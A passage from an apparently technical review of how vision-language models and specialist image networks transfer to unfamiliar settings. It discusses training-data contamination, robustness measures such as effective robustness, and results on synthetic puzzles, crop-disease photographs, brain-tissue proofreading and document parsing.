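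CLIP is the best-studied case because researchers can search LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, and train copies of CLIP on chosen parts of it. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, used zero-shot, was much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found this advantage only on real collections of photographs, not under other kinds of shift, and suggested that overlap with the training data produced the gains.

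Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested that suspicion on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was more accurate on drawings that resembled its training images, identifying 69% of those with duplicates in its training data but only 35% of those without a similar image there.

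They then added ImageNet's training images to a version of LAION without duplicates, about 201 million images in all. From this they removed 8.3 million images that were closer to a test drawing than anything in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, compared with 50.2% before the removal. ImageNet-trained models of similar ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%. Near-copies therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's lead of some 36, which suggested that CLIP did transfer well to drawings.

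A year later, however, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that a training set free of copies of test images (sample contamination) can still contain many different images in the same style (domain contamination). The training set that the earlier work had cleaned of near-copies still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions.

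To remove all renditions from the training data, the researchers labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to tell renditions from photographs. Filtering with these classifiers left 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. They trained CLIP on these images and, for comparison, on sets of the same size that mixed photographs and renditions.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
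|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the full collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP models trained without renditions lost more than half their accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The result was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone would probably not prevent the loss. These models were small by today's standards, and nobody outside the laboratories that build frontier models can repeat the experiment on one. Still, the most likely interpretation is that broad training helps mainly by leaving fewer settings unseen.

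That is often good enough for an organisation choosing a model. If a frontier model's training data covered the organisation's type of microscope, the organisation still benefits, even though no transfer took place. Contamination is harmful when someone uses a score from a well-covered hospital to predict the score at a poorly covered one, or on an instrument released last month.

Testers have three main ways to guard against it. They can use images taken after the model's release, which rules out copies but not similar images from the same source. They can use private images, such as an organisation's unpublished archive, although these may not stay private once a provider has received them. Or they can generate images by program, as VisRO does, and make a new set for every test. However, VisRO's code is public, so a developer could train on puzzles from the same generator. None of the three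 methods removes domain contamination. A newly generated maze, for example, still resembles the mazes on the internet.

### Measures of transfer and their flaws

There are several ways to measure transfer using a familiar test set and an unfamiliar one. Below, acc_in and acc_out are a model's accuracies in and out of distribution.

| Measure | Formula | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | acc_out | Mixes transfer with general skill |
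| Absolute drop | acc_in − acc_out | Is small for models that start low |
| Retained fraction | acc_out / acc_in | Counts lucky guesses as skill |
| Worst-site accuracy | lowest accuracy at any site | Is noisy when sites have few images |
| Leave-one-site-out accuracy | average accuracy at each site for a model trained on all the others | Requires retraining |
| Effective robustness | ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in) | Depends on the models behind β |

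Accuracy at a new site and the drop in accuracy from the original site can rank models differently. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model drops more but is still more accurate at the new site. A farm that will use the model only there should choose the second and ignore the drop. The drop matters more to someone who has to predict accuracy at other sites from a score at the original site.

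The retained fraction needs a correction for guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model that guesses at random scores 50% in every setting, so it retains 100% of its accuracy. If c is the score expected from guessing, (acc_out − c) / (acc_in − c) gives the fraction of above-chance accuracy that the model retains. A model that falls from 90% to 70% on such a task retains 78% of its accuracy but 50% of its above-chance accuracy.

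Worst-site accuracy is the right measure when success at one clinic can't make up for failure at another. But the lowest of many noisy scores will be low by chance alone. If a model's true accuracy is 90% at each of 20 clinics, and each clinic tests it on 50 images, the lowest score will average about 81%. Evaluators should retest the worst clinic on new images before concluding that it has a problem.

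Leave-one-site-out testing makes fuller use of the available sites. With five hospitals, a team trains five models, each on four hospitals, and tests each model on the hospital left out. The results estimate performance at a sixth hospital if it differs from the five about as much as they differ from each other. If all five use the same brand of scanner, the test doesn't measure performance on another brand. No one can apply the method to a frontier model, because that would mean retraining the model without one hospital's images.

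Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate transfer from general skill. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on the usual test set against their accuracy on ImageNet-V2. All the models did worse on ImageNet-V2, but the points lay almost exactly on one line. That line gives β(x), the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy x, and ρ is the amount by which a model beats the expectation. Since accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1, the fit uses a rescaled version, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains:

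logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Most methods meant to make models robust had a ρ near zero on the new photo collections. Training on far more data sometimes helped slightly. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had a ρ of −0.2 points.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed that such lines are common. They trained more than 3,000 models and found close fits for several kinds of shift, including satellite images from later years (R² = 0.98). Changing the design, the size of the training set or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it. Where this holds, an organisation can choose the model that scores best in the original setting and expect it to score best in the unseen one.

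This relationship doesn't always hold, and the most worrying exception is medical. On breast-tissue images from a hospital absent from training, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy in distribution scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Differences in how the new hospital stained and photographed its tissue can't alone explain this spread, because all the models were tested on the same images. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the spread but didn't eliminate it. The relationship was also weaker for new camera-trap locations. A laboratory can't know whether the relationship holds for its own task until it has tested several models on images from another site.

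The line also helps explain why larger models seem to transfer better. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy on altered images, but that their higher in-distribution accuracy accounted for the gain. In one family of models, the correlation between size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses the same control to check whether language models that do well on one unfamiliar test also do well on another. Without this control, scores on two tests can appear correlated only because better models score higher on both.

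CLIP sits well above the ImageNet line, but its effective robustness is hard to interpret because the baseline models learned from ImageNet alone, while CLIP learned from a far wider collection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues calculated ρ for their photograph-only CLIP and found that it matched ordinary CLIP on unfamiliar photographs but fell far short on renditions. A high ρ can therefore come from training data that covered the supposedly new setting. It also does not guarantee that a model is useful. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes that effective robustness is distinct from accuracy, and that a good model needs both.

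### The measures applied to VisRO

VisRO allows a comparison of these measures on current models. Han and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma 2, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on the 600,000 puzzles and 100,000 general examples. They trained 24 million weights in the connector and a LoRA correction to the language model. They tested the frontier models zero-shot, at their highest reasoning settings and without tools.

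| Model | In distribution | Out of distribution | Drop | Retained | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.1 | 74.7 | 11.4 | 87% | +18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2 | 71.4 | 10.8 | 87% | +20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8 | 40.0 | 22.8 | 64% | +8 |
| PaliGemma 2, fine-tuned | 62.6 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50% | −1 |
| PaliGemma 2, AdaLoop | 75.2 | 43.9 | 31.3 | 58% | +1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 52% | +2 |
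| PaliGemma 2, zero-shot | 12.9 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 68% | +2 |

Fine-tuned PaliGemma 2 and Claude Opus 5.5 score almost the same in distribution, but Opus 5.5 is 8.5 points ahead on the unfamiliar puzzles. An organisation that tested only familiar images would have seen no reason to prefer either model. Opus 5.5 also has the smaller drop between the two settings and retains a larger fraction of its in-distribution score.

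For models lower in the table, the size of the drop and the share of accuracy retained are misleading measures of transfer. Grok 4.6 has a much smaller drop than Opus 5.5, but only because its accuracy started at 29.2%. PaliGemma 2 before fine-tuning has the smallest drop of all and retains a larger share of its accuracy than Opus 5.5, yet it solves only 8.8% of unfamiliar puzzles. Fine-tuning made its drop seven times as large but raised its accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles to 31.5%. Taori and colleagues call this kind of gain relative robustness, and here it is 22.7 points.

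The values of ρ come from a line through nine fine-tuned models in Han and colleagues' results, three versions each of PaliGemma 2, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The fit is close (R² = 0.99):

logit β(x) = 0.78 · logit(x) − 1.15

For Opus 5.5, x is 0.628 and its logit is 0.52. The formula gives −0.74, which converts back to an expected accuracy of 32%. The actual score was 40.0%, so ρ is about 8 points. The values for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and the untrained PaliGemma 2 are less reliable, because the nine models scored between 50% and 75% in distribution and these four scored outside that range.

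AdaLoop, the paper's training method, is a good test of what ρ adds. An ordinary VLM encodes an image once, whatever the question. AdaLoop runs a group of the vision encoder's layers up to three times, feeding each pass's output into the next. It also uses the question to adjust how strongly each visual feature counts, and keeps the encoder's original weights frozen. On PaliGemma 2, the adjustment alone raised accuracy from 62.6 to 72.4 in distribution and from 31.5 to 40.0 out of distribution. Also repeating the layers raised accuracy to 75.2 and 43.9.

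This large practical gain puts a model with 3 billion parameters roughly level with Opus 5.5 on the unfamiliar puzzles. But ρ stays close to zero, and the drop is still 31 points. AdaLoop improved PaliGemma 2 on the puzzles in general, and the model's out-of-distribution accuracy rose about as much as the line predicts.

The comparison with the frontier models is imprecise because Han and colleagues tested them on only 360 images per test set, a tenth of the 3,600 used for the fine-tuned models. The 95% interval around Opus 5.5's score of 40.0 is about 5 points in each direction, so its true lead over fine-tuned PaliGemma 2 could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. The near-tie in distribution is equally uncertain.

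As far as anyone knows, the frontier models had no VisRO training, so the familiar set was familiar only to PaliGemma 2. The frontier models' scores fell mainly because the second set is harder or stranger. Gemini 4 Argon lost 11 points and Opus 5.5 lost 23, so a good part of PaliGemma 2's 31-point drop is probably due to difficulty too. The rest is a plausible estimate of how much training on a narrow range of puzzles lowered its score, but the test can't measure this exactly.

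That loss looks larger in the results on all 24 kinds of puzzle. The AdaLoop version of PaliGemma 2 scored 69.9 in distribution and 24.5 out of distribution, while Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 and 48.7. The two models were almost equally accurate in distribution, but the fine-tuned model was only about half as accurate as Opus 5.5 out of distribution. That gap is far too wide to be due to sampling error.

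The averages combine very different shifts. In the metro-map task, the unfamiliar set has four new drawing styles but the same types of question. Gemini 4 Argon barely changed (95.0 to 93.3), while Opus 5.5 fell from 83.3 to 63.3. In the block task, where the unfamiliar structures are larger, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 65.0 to 8.3 and GPT-6 Astra from 93.3 to 88.3. Each score is based on 60 images and could be off by up to 13 points, but sampling error can't explain a fall of 57 points. A single transfer score for Gemini 4 Argon would therefore mislead anyone dealing with only new styles or only larger structures.

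If each kind of puzzle stands in for a site, worst-site accuracy is much lower than the average. Gemini 4 Argon's worst score on the six main tasks is 35.0, on unfamiliar mazes. GPT-6 Astra's is 33.3 and Opus 5.5's is 16.7, both on overlapping symbols, and Grok 4.6 solved none of the pipe puzzles. For leave-one-site-out testing, a team could train on all the metro-map styles but one, test on that one, and repeat this for every style. VisRO's fixed split takes less compute, but the result may depend on which styles its designers held out.

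### Answer formats and wrong labels

All these measures rely on answers marked wrong actually being wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this assumption fails for five generative VLMs on ImageNet. The scores are dated, since the best of the five was GPT-4o, released in 2024, but the scoring problems still apply.

On the same 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing between the right class and three random ones, 90.7% when the three wrong classes were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when given the full list of 1,000 classes. If a test at one site offered the right class and three random ones, and a test at another offered the full list, accuracy would drop by about 25 points between the sites even if the images were the same.

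A VLM's measured accuracy also depends on how answers outside the list are marked. Given all 1,000 classes, GPT-4o named something else for 5.3% of images, and another VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, did so for 26.8%. Earlier studies marked such answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to find the listed class closest in meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. When they gave it no list and matched its free answer to a class in the same way, its accuracy reached 62.0%. Strict marking therefore favours specialist networks in comparisons, because they can't answer outside their list.

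Scoring rules can also exaggerate a drop in accuracy. One of VisRO's tasks is to find all the matching pairs of icons, and an answer counts only if the whole set is right. The hardest familiar puzzles have six pairs and the unfamiliar ones have eight. A model that finds each pair with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would solve 74% of six-pair puzzles and 66% of eight-pair ones. The lower score would look like a failure of transfer even though the model finds each pair just as reliably. Reporting the share of pairs found would avoid this.

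Errors in the labels are harder to notice. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet images, allowing several labels where an image had several objects. For 9.6% of the images, the original label was not among the new ones. Another 4.3% had no correct ImageNet class, and the study counted any answer to these as right. The new labels raised GPT-4o's score from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, the best of the supervised networks, stayed at 90%, so the gap shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

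The likely reason is that supervised networks had learned patterns in the original labels, including the mistakes. Where the annotators chose a single label that differed from the original, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. The annotators could see suggestions from other models while labelling, which may have influenced them. EVA-02 was still the best classifier overall on the new labels, but its lead was about half as large as on the original labels.

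A trained model's score at its home site can therefore be too high, because the model has learned its own laboratory's labelling habits and is tested against labels that share them. At a new site with different annotators, it loses this advantage, and the drop in its score looks like a failure to handle the new images. A prompted model never had the advantage, so its drop looks smaller. To find out how much of a drop comes from the labels, an organisation can have the same people label a sample of images from both sites, without telling them which site each image came from, and score both models again on the new labels.

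## Controlled tests of transfer: crop disease and brain tissue

Two studies from 2026 trained several kinds of model on the same labelled images and then tested them in a new setting. One trained models on laboratory photographs of diseased crops and tested them on photographs from fields. The other trained them on images of brain tissue from mice and flies and tested them on images from humans and zebrafish. Fine-tuned VLMs handled the change better than specialist networks in much of this work, but not all. Neither study tested a frontier model in the new setting.

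### Crop disease in the laboratory and the field

*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) combines 12 public datasets into 65 classes. Each class is either a crop with a particular disease, such as tomato with bacterial spot, or a healthy crop. The images include laboratory photographs with plain backgrounds and even lighting, and field photographs with cluttered backgrounds and changing light. To even out the classes, the team cut the collection from 111,307 images to 28,482, and used 80% of the remaining images for training.

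They trained three versions of each of seven models: one on laboratory images only, one on field images only, and one on both. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network of similar size, were specialist networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP and Google's SigLIP were contrastive VLMs, which the team kept frozen and fitted with a linear probe. The other three were generative VLMs, which the team fine-tuned with LoRA. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, and random guessing scored 1.9 on the laboratory and field images together.

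| Model | Lab-trained: lab | Lab-trained: field | Field-trained: lab | Field-trained: field | Trained on both: lab | Trained on both: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 73.2 | 97.2 | 69.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.5 | 6.3 | 12.8 | 78.8 | 97.1 | 74.6 |
| SigLIP, linear probe | 94.9 | 13.5 | 19.8 | 75.6 | 93.1 | 72.9 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 95.8 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 77.0 | 95.6 | 74.5 |
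| SmolVLM-500M, LoRA | 94.5 | 18.3 | 10.6 | 67.3 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LoRA | 88.8 | 23.8 | 15.7 | 73.7 | 92.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LoRA | 94.1 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 73.8 | 92.8 | 78.4 |

Lab-trained ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 97.5 on laboratory images but 6.3 in the field. CLIP fell from 95.8 to 11.0, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 94.1 to 24.6. Qwen transferred better than ConvNeXt, with a field score about four times as high, but a grower couldn't use either model. A single score for all the test images would have hidden most of this, because lab-trained ConvNeXt scored 56.9 on the combined set and lab-trained Qwen scored 58.6.

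The choice of training images mattered much more than the choice of model. Replacing lab-trained ConvNeXt with lab-trained Qwen raised the field score by 18 points. Adding field photographs to ConvNeXt's training raised its field score by 68 points and barely lowered its score on laboratory images. When trained on both kinds of image, all seven models scored between 68.7 and 78.4 in the field, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored highest.

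But ConvNeXt trained only on field photographs has the highest field score in the table, 78.8, although Qwen has about 300 times as many weights. On this evidence, a grower who already has labelled field photographs has little reason to pay for the larger model.

Differences of a few points between models mean little here, because ConvNeXt's field scores ranged from 69.2 to 76.7 when the team trained it on both settings with nine combinations of batch size and learning rate. The collapse after laboratory training was much more consistent, with all nine lab-trained versions of ConvNeXt scoring between 5.5 and 7.6 in the field.

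Mooraj and colleagues conclude that models trained on field images perform better on laboratory images than lab-trained models do on field images. Their results support this for the specialist networks and the contrastive VLMs, but all three generative VLMs showed the reverse. Training on messy images is therefore not a reliable substitute for training on images from the setting where the model will be used.

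Training a model on images from more than one setting can also make it worse. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026), in *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?*, adapted general vision networks to outline mitochondria in two public collections of electron-microscope images. The networks did well when adapted to one collection, but worse when trained on both together. Adding images from a new setting is still the obvious thing to try, but the laboratory should then check that the model hasn't got worse in the old one.

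As in Kisel and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the generative VLMs sometimes gave answers outside the list of classes, and Mooraj and colleagues counted these as wrong. Such answers were rare for most of the fine-tuned versions, but about 8% of the field-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers matched no class. Some of the unusable answers named things that don't exist, such as "icicle apple", and some were too vague to match one disease. About 40% were blank, which is at least easier to notice than a wrong class.

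### Classes missing from the laboratory images

The laboratory and field photographs differ in more than background and lighting. Mooraj and colleagues labelled each image as laboratory or field according to its source dataset, so the crops, cameras and labelling habits may also differ. The diseases certainly differ, because the three laboratory datasets cover at most 45 of the 65 classes. A model trained only on laboratory images therefore sees no examples of at least 20 classes.

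This lowers the highest score that a lab-trained model could reach in the field. Three olive classes and one orange class have laboratory images only, so at most 41 of the 45 laboratory classes can also appear in the field. Together with the 20 classes that have only field images, that makes 61 field classes. A model that was perfect on the 41 and got nothing right on the other 20 would have a macro-F1 of

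41 / 61 = 67%

Its real limit is lower still, because it must assign every photograph of the 20 unknown classes to a class it knows. Each of these mistakes counts as a false positive for that class, which it may otherwise recognise well.

Missing classes therefore explain a substantial part of the fall in every lab-trained model's score, but not all of it, since ConvNeXt's 6.3 is less than a tenth of even this generous limit. They also don't explain the gap between ConvNeXt and Qwen, which were trained on the same classes. Some of the 68-point gain from adding field photographs came from showing ConvNeXt at least 20 classes for the first time, and the rest from teaching it what familiar diseases look like in a field. Scoring the lab-trained models only on the classes that both settings share would separate the two effects.

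Mooraj and colleagues did a related check, but only on models trained on both laboratory and field images. They divided the classes with at least 11 field photographs in the test set into 12 balanced classes, which had similar numbers of laboratory and field images in training, and 8 classes with mostly laboratory images.

| Kind of model | Field F1, balanced classes | Field F1, mostly laboratory classes |
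|---|---|---|
| Specialist network | 82.0 | 72.1 |
| Contrastive VLM | 79.2 | 72.2 |
| Generative VLM | 82.4 | 76.6 |

The specialist network and the generative VLM performed almost equally well on the balanced classes. The VLM had an advantage, of 4.5 points, only where field photographs were scarce in training. This is weak evidence that a VLM needs fewer examples from the new setting. The 8 classes had at most 23 field photographs each in the test set, fewer than 200 in total, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

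*AgriPath* didn't test a prompted frontier model, so it can't show how well one would do in the field. The closest model it tested was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from 2025, before fine-tuning. On laboratory and field images combined, that model scored 2.2 when asked only for the crop and disease, 10.6 when given a list of all 65 classes, and 66.9 when given four options. The four-option test is much easier than the one the fine-tuned models took, which required choosing among all 65 classes.

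### Proofreading the wiring of a brain

Proofreading the first complete fly connectome, a full map of the brain's wiring, took an estimated 33 years of human work. *ConnectomeBench* showed models pictures of the reconstructed neurons as 3D shapes, from the top, side and front, rather than the microscope images. The best prompted models of 2025 were useful for some decisions and poor at others.

The general-purpose models were good at identifying what kind of object a shape was, such as a neuron or a loose cell nucleus. On mouse tissue, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 59% for a ResNet-50 trained on about 290 examples. The general-purpose models were worse at detecting wrongly joined neurons (merge errors). The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 63% right on fly tissue and 62% on mouse tissue. A trained ResNet-50 got 77% and 80%, about the same as people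 trained in the task.

The split-error task was to judge whether two segments belong to the same neuron. *ConnectomeBench* examined o4-mini's reasoning on mouse examples and found some false assumptions. For instance, the model treated a large gap between two segments as proof that they were separate, although missing images often cause such gaps. Adding seven rules to the prompt to correct these mistakes raised o4-mini's accuracy from 68% to 79% on the mouse and from 63% to 75% on the fly. It then outperformed ResNet-50 on both species but remained below human accuracy (90% on the mouse and 84% on the fly).

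The fly result is a small example of transfer through a prompt, since the rules came from mistakes on mouse tissue. The rules were less reliable in a version of the task where o4-mini had to choose between two candidate segments. They helped on mouse tissue, but the model's score on fly tissue fell from 83% to 79%, a change well within the margin of error.

Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) have since released a much larger dataset in *ConnectomeBench2*, with 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, fly, human and zebrafish brains, along with 3D shapes and electron-microscope images. A single vision transformer trained on it matched human accuracy on split and merge errors across the four species. The team also found that a measure of how far new data is from the training data predicts where accuracy will fall.

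### Four examples or thousands of labels

Li and colleagues used raw microscope images for all four kinds of question. Two of these concern synapses. In the first, the model has to identify whether a spot marked with a circle contains a synapse. In the second, the markers A and B sit on either side of a synapse, and the model has to identify which side sends the signal. The training and test images come from different parts of the tissue.

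The other two questions use sites from ConnectomeBench2. For split errors, the question is whether the red and blue segments in an image belong to the same neuron. The right answer is yes if proofreaders joined them. For merge errors, the question is whether a segment shown in red is a single neuron. The right answer is no if proofreaders cut it apart.

These questions also need examples with nothing to correct. As such examples, the documentation for *ConnectomeBench2* describes neighbouring segments from different neurons, including pairs that meet at a synapse, and ordinary junctions within neurons that people had already checked. It also advises against using one of the four views, a slanted slice, for merge errors, because the slice's angle depends on where the two correct pieces lie and could give the answer away. Li and colleagues left that view out.

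The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The arrows run from the zero-shot score to the score with four labelled examples from the same species in the prompt. "Best LoRA" is the highest score among the fine-tuned open-weight VLMs, of which there were 19 for the synapse questions and three for the others.

| Question and species | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best LoRA | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
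|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse present, fly | 59.7 → 79.4 | 59.7 → 68.2 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Sending side, fly | 77.2 → 83.1 | 63.4 → 65.7 | 91.1 | 82.6 |
| Synapse present, mouse | 45.0 → 56.3 | 57.2 → 62.2 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
| Sending side, mouse | 56.8 → 60.9 | 52.0 → 53.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Split error, fly | 63.0 → 74.4 | 64.7 → 66.4 | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Split error, mouse | 67.2 → 74.1 | 73.1 → 76.4 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
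| Merge error, fly | 57.0 → 67.7 | 57.0 → 61.9 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| Merge error, mouse | 67.6 → 65.7 | 67.3 → 68.0 | 84.6 | 85.9 |

Four examples improved the frontier models' results in every case but one, sometimes by a lot. On the sending side of fly synapses, where there were only 170 training pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol with four examples matched ConvNeXt. On the same question for the mouse, with 3,000 training pairs, ConvNeXt was 35 points ahead. The amount of labelled data may help explain the difference, but it is unlikely to be the only reason, since fly and mouse synapses also look different.

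The frontier models received one image per question, had to answer in one word, and were limited to 64 tokens (short chunks of text) per reply. They may do better with tools for zooming in and more room to reason, and newer versions have come out since. Still, they would have to gain 12 to 35 points to match ConvNeXt on six of the eight questions.

The "best LoRA" column favours the fine-tuned VLMs because the best one for each question was picked after the results were known. On the sending side of fly synapses, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 91.1, but the other 18 VLMs scored no higher than 76.2, which put them all behind ConvNeXt. A laboratory that had to choose one VLM in advance could easily have picked a worse one. However, one LoRA adapter handled both synapse questions and another handled both proofreading questions, while the specialist networks needed separate training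 for each question.

The differences almost disappear with enough labels. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned three VLMs on the full training set of ConnectomeBench2, which contains 531,734 decisions from all four species. All three came within about one percentage point of the dataset's own vision transformer, which scored 94.2% on split errors and 91.1% on merge errors using microscope images alone. This result doesn't test transfer, because the training set included human and zebrafish data.

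### From mouse and fly to human and zebrafish

To test transfer, Li and colleagues trained three VLMs and three specialist networks only on mouse and fly sites, with 3,000 sites per species for each kind of error. They then applied the models unchanged to human and zebrafish tissue. In the table, "trained" is the average of the mouse and fly scores.

| Model | Split: trained | Split: human | Split: zebrafish | Merge: trained | Merge: human | Merge: zebrafish |
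|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 90.0 | 83.1 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 77.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, LoRA | 86.2 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, LoRA | 88.9 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 81.4 | 59.8 | 70.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.5 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 82.8 | 66.9 | 74.7 |
| ViT-S/14 | 83.1 | 65.7 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 57.9 | 65.6 |

Scores fall much less than in the crop study, partly because the questions stayed the same and had only two possible answers, so no model had to identify a class it had never seen. The two studies also use different metrics, and random guessing scores 50% in this one.

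On merge errors, the best VLM beat the best specialist network on both new species. Gemma 4 12B scored 77.3% on human tissue and 82.7% on zebrafish, compared with 66.9% and 74.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. On split errors, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored slightly higher than the best VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, with 85.4% compared with 83.1% on human tissue and 89.3% compared with 88.0% on zebrafish.

Not every VLM transferred well. On split errors, InternVL3-8B lost about 11 points on average when tested on the new species, more than ResNet-50 (7) or ConvNeXt (5), and it ended up well behind both. It was also slightly behind ConvNeXt on zebrafish merge errors. A laboratory would therefore need to test a particular VLM before assuming that it transfers better than a specialist network.

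Gemma's result would have been hard to predict from the merge-error scores on the familiar species, mouse and fly. Gemma had the lowest score of the three VLMs there, and ConvNeXt had the highest of all six models. A laboratory that chose a model by those scores would have picked ConvNeXt and been 8 to 10 points worse off on the new species.

Comparing models that were similarly accurate on the species they were trained on gives a more cautious estimate of the VLMs' advantage. Qwen3.5-9B and ConvNeXt had nearly the same accuracy on merge errors in mouse and fly tissue, at 82.4% and 82.8%, but Qwen scored 5.0 points higher on human tissue and 2.6 points higher on zebrafish. If that pair is typical, a fine-tuned VLM has a modest advantage on new tissue for merge errors and none for split errors.

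The merge-error result may also be based on less data than a reader would assume from the table. Li and colleagues give neither the number of sites in the transfer test nor confidence intervals. The full ConnectomeBench2 test set has thousands of split-error sites for each new species, but only 60 merge-error sites for humans and 54 for zebrafish. If the transfer test used only those, each merge-error score would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 points, and chance alone could produce Gemma's lead over ConvNeXt. But the training set is about five times as large, and these models hadn't trained on its human or zebrafish sites, so the test could have included them. It might then have had a few hundred merge-error sites per species, and a 10-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance.

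Here too, it is uncertain what was new to the models. The four species come from separate mapping projects, so the tissue preparation and microscope probably differed between species as well. The VLMs' general training may also have included published pictures of human or zebrafish brain tissue, whereas the ImageNet networks were trained only on everyday photographs beforehand.

Li and colleagues suggest that the VLMs transfer better because large-scale training on images and text gives them context that small models lack. That is plausible, but their VLMs are also hundreds of times larger than their specialist networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of broader training data. Gemma 4 12B also differs in having no separate vision encoder to freeze, so fine-tuning could change how it processed the image from the start, as it could in the specialist networks.

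Whatever the reason, the result supports fine-tuning a large pretrained model rather than prompting one. Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 on human or zebrafish tissue. The two models' scores on mouse and fly tissue are a rough guide to how they would do, because as far as anyone knows neither had special training on those species either. On merge errors, the frontier models scored between 62% and 68% when given four examples. That is close to ConvNeXt's 66.9% on human tissue, so a frontier model might match a specialist network there, although Gemma would probably still beat it. On split errors, they scored between 66% and 76%, well below ConvNeXt's 85% and 89% on the two species it had never seen.

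## Documents and wildlife photographs: results that complicate the picture

On brain tissue from new species, the best fine-tuned VLM detected merge errors more accurately than much smaller specialist networks. Researchers have also tested models of very different sizes in new settings in document reading and wildlife monitoring. In both fields, the results only partly support a general rule that large models transfer and small ones don't.

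### Small parsers lead on clean documents

Document parsing turns an image of a page into structured text that keeps the tables, formulas and reading order. The usual benchmark, OmniDocBench, averages scores for text, formulas and tables into an overall score out of 100. The text score is based on how many characters would have to change to correct the text, and the table score covers both layout and contents.

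Models with about a billion parameters do best. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports that on version 1.6 of the benchmark, GLM-OCR, with 0.9 billion parameters, scores 95.2, compared with 92.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 89.8 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. These small parsers are closer to fine-tuned VLMs than to specialist networks. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to find the text blocks, tables and formulas on the page, and a 0.9-billion-parameter VLM to read them.

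*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* ranks its own 5-billion-parameter model first, with a score of 96.96, and several creators of OmniDocBench also worked on MinerU2.5, whose successor scores 95.8, so the exact order at the top deserves little weight. But ten other parsers from several companies, each with at most 4 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 3 Pro, so the small models' lead doesn't depend on one team's figures. The general models in the ranking date from 2025, and newer ones might narrow the gap.

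### The same pages, warped and tilted

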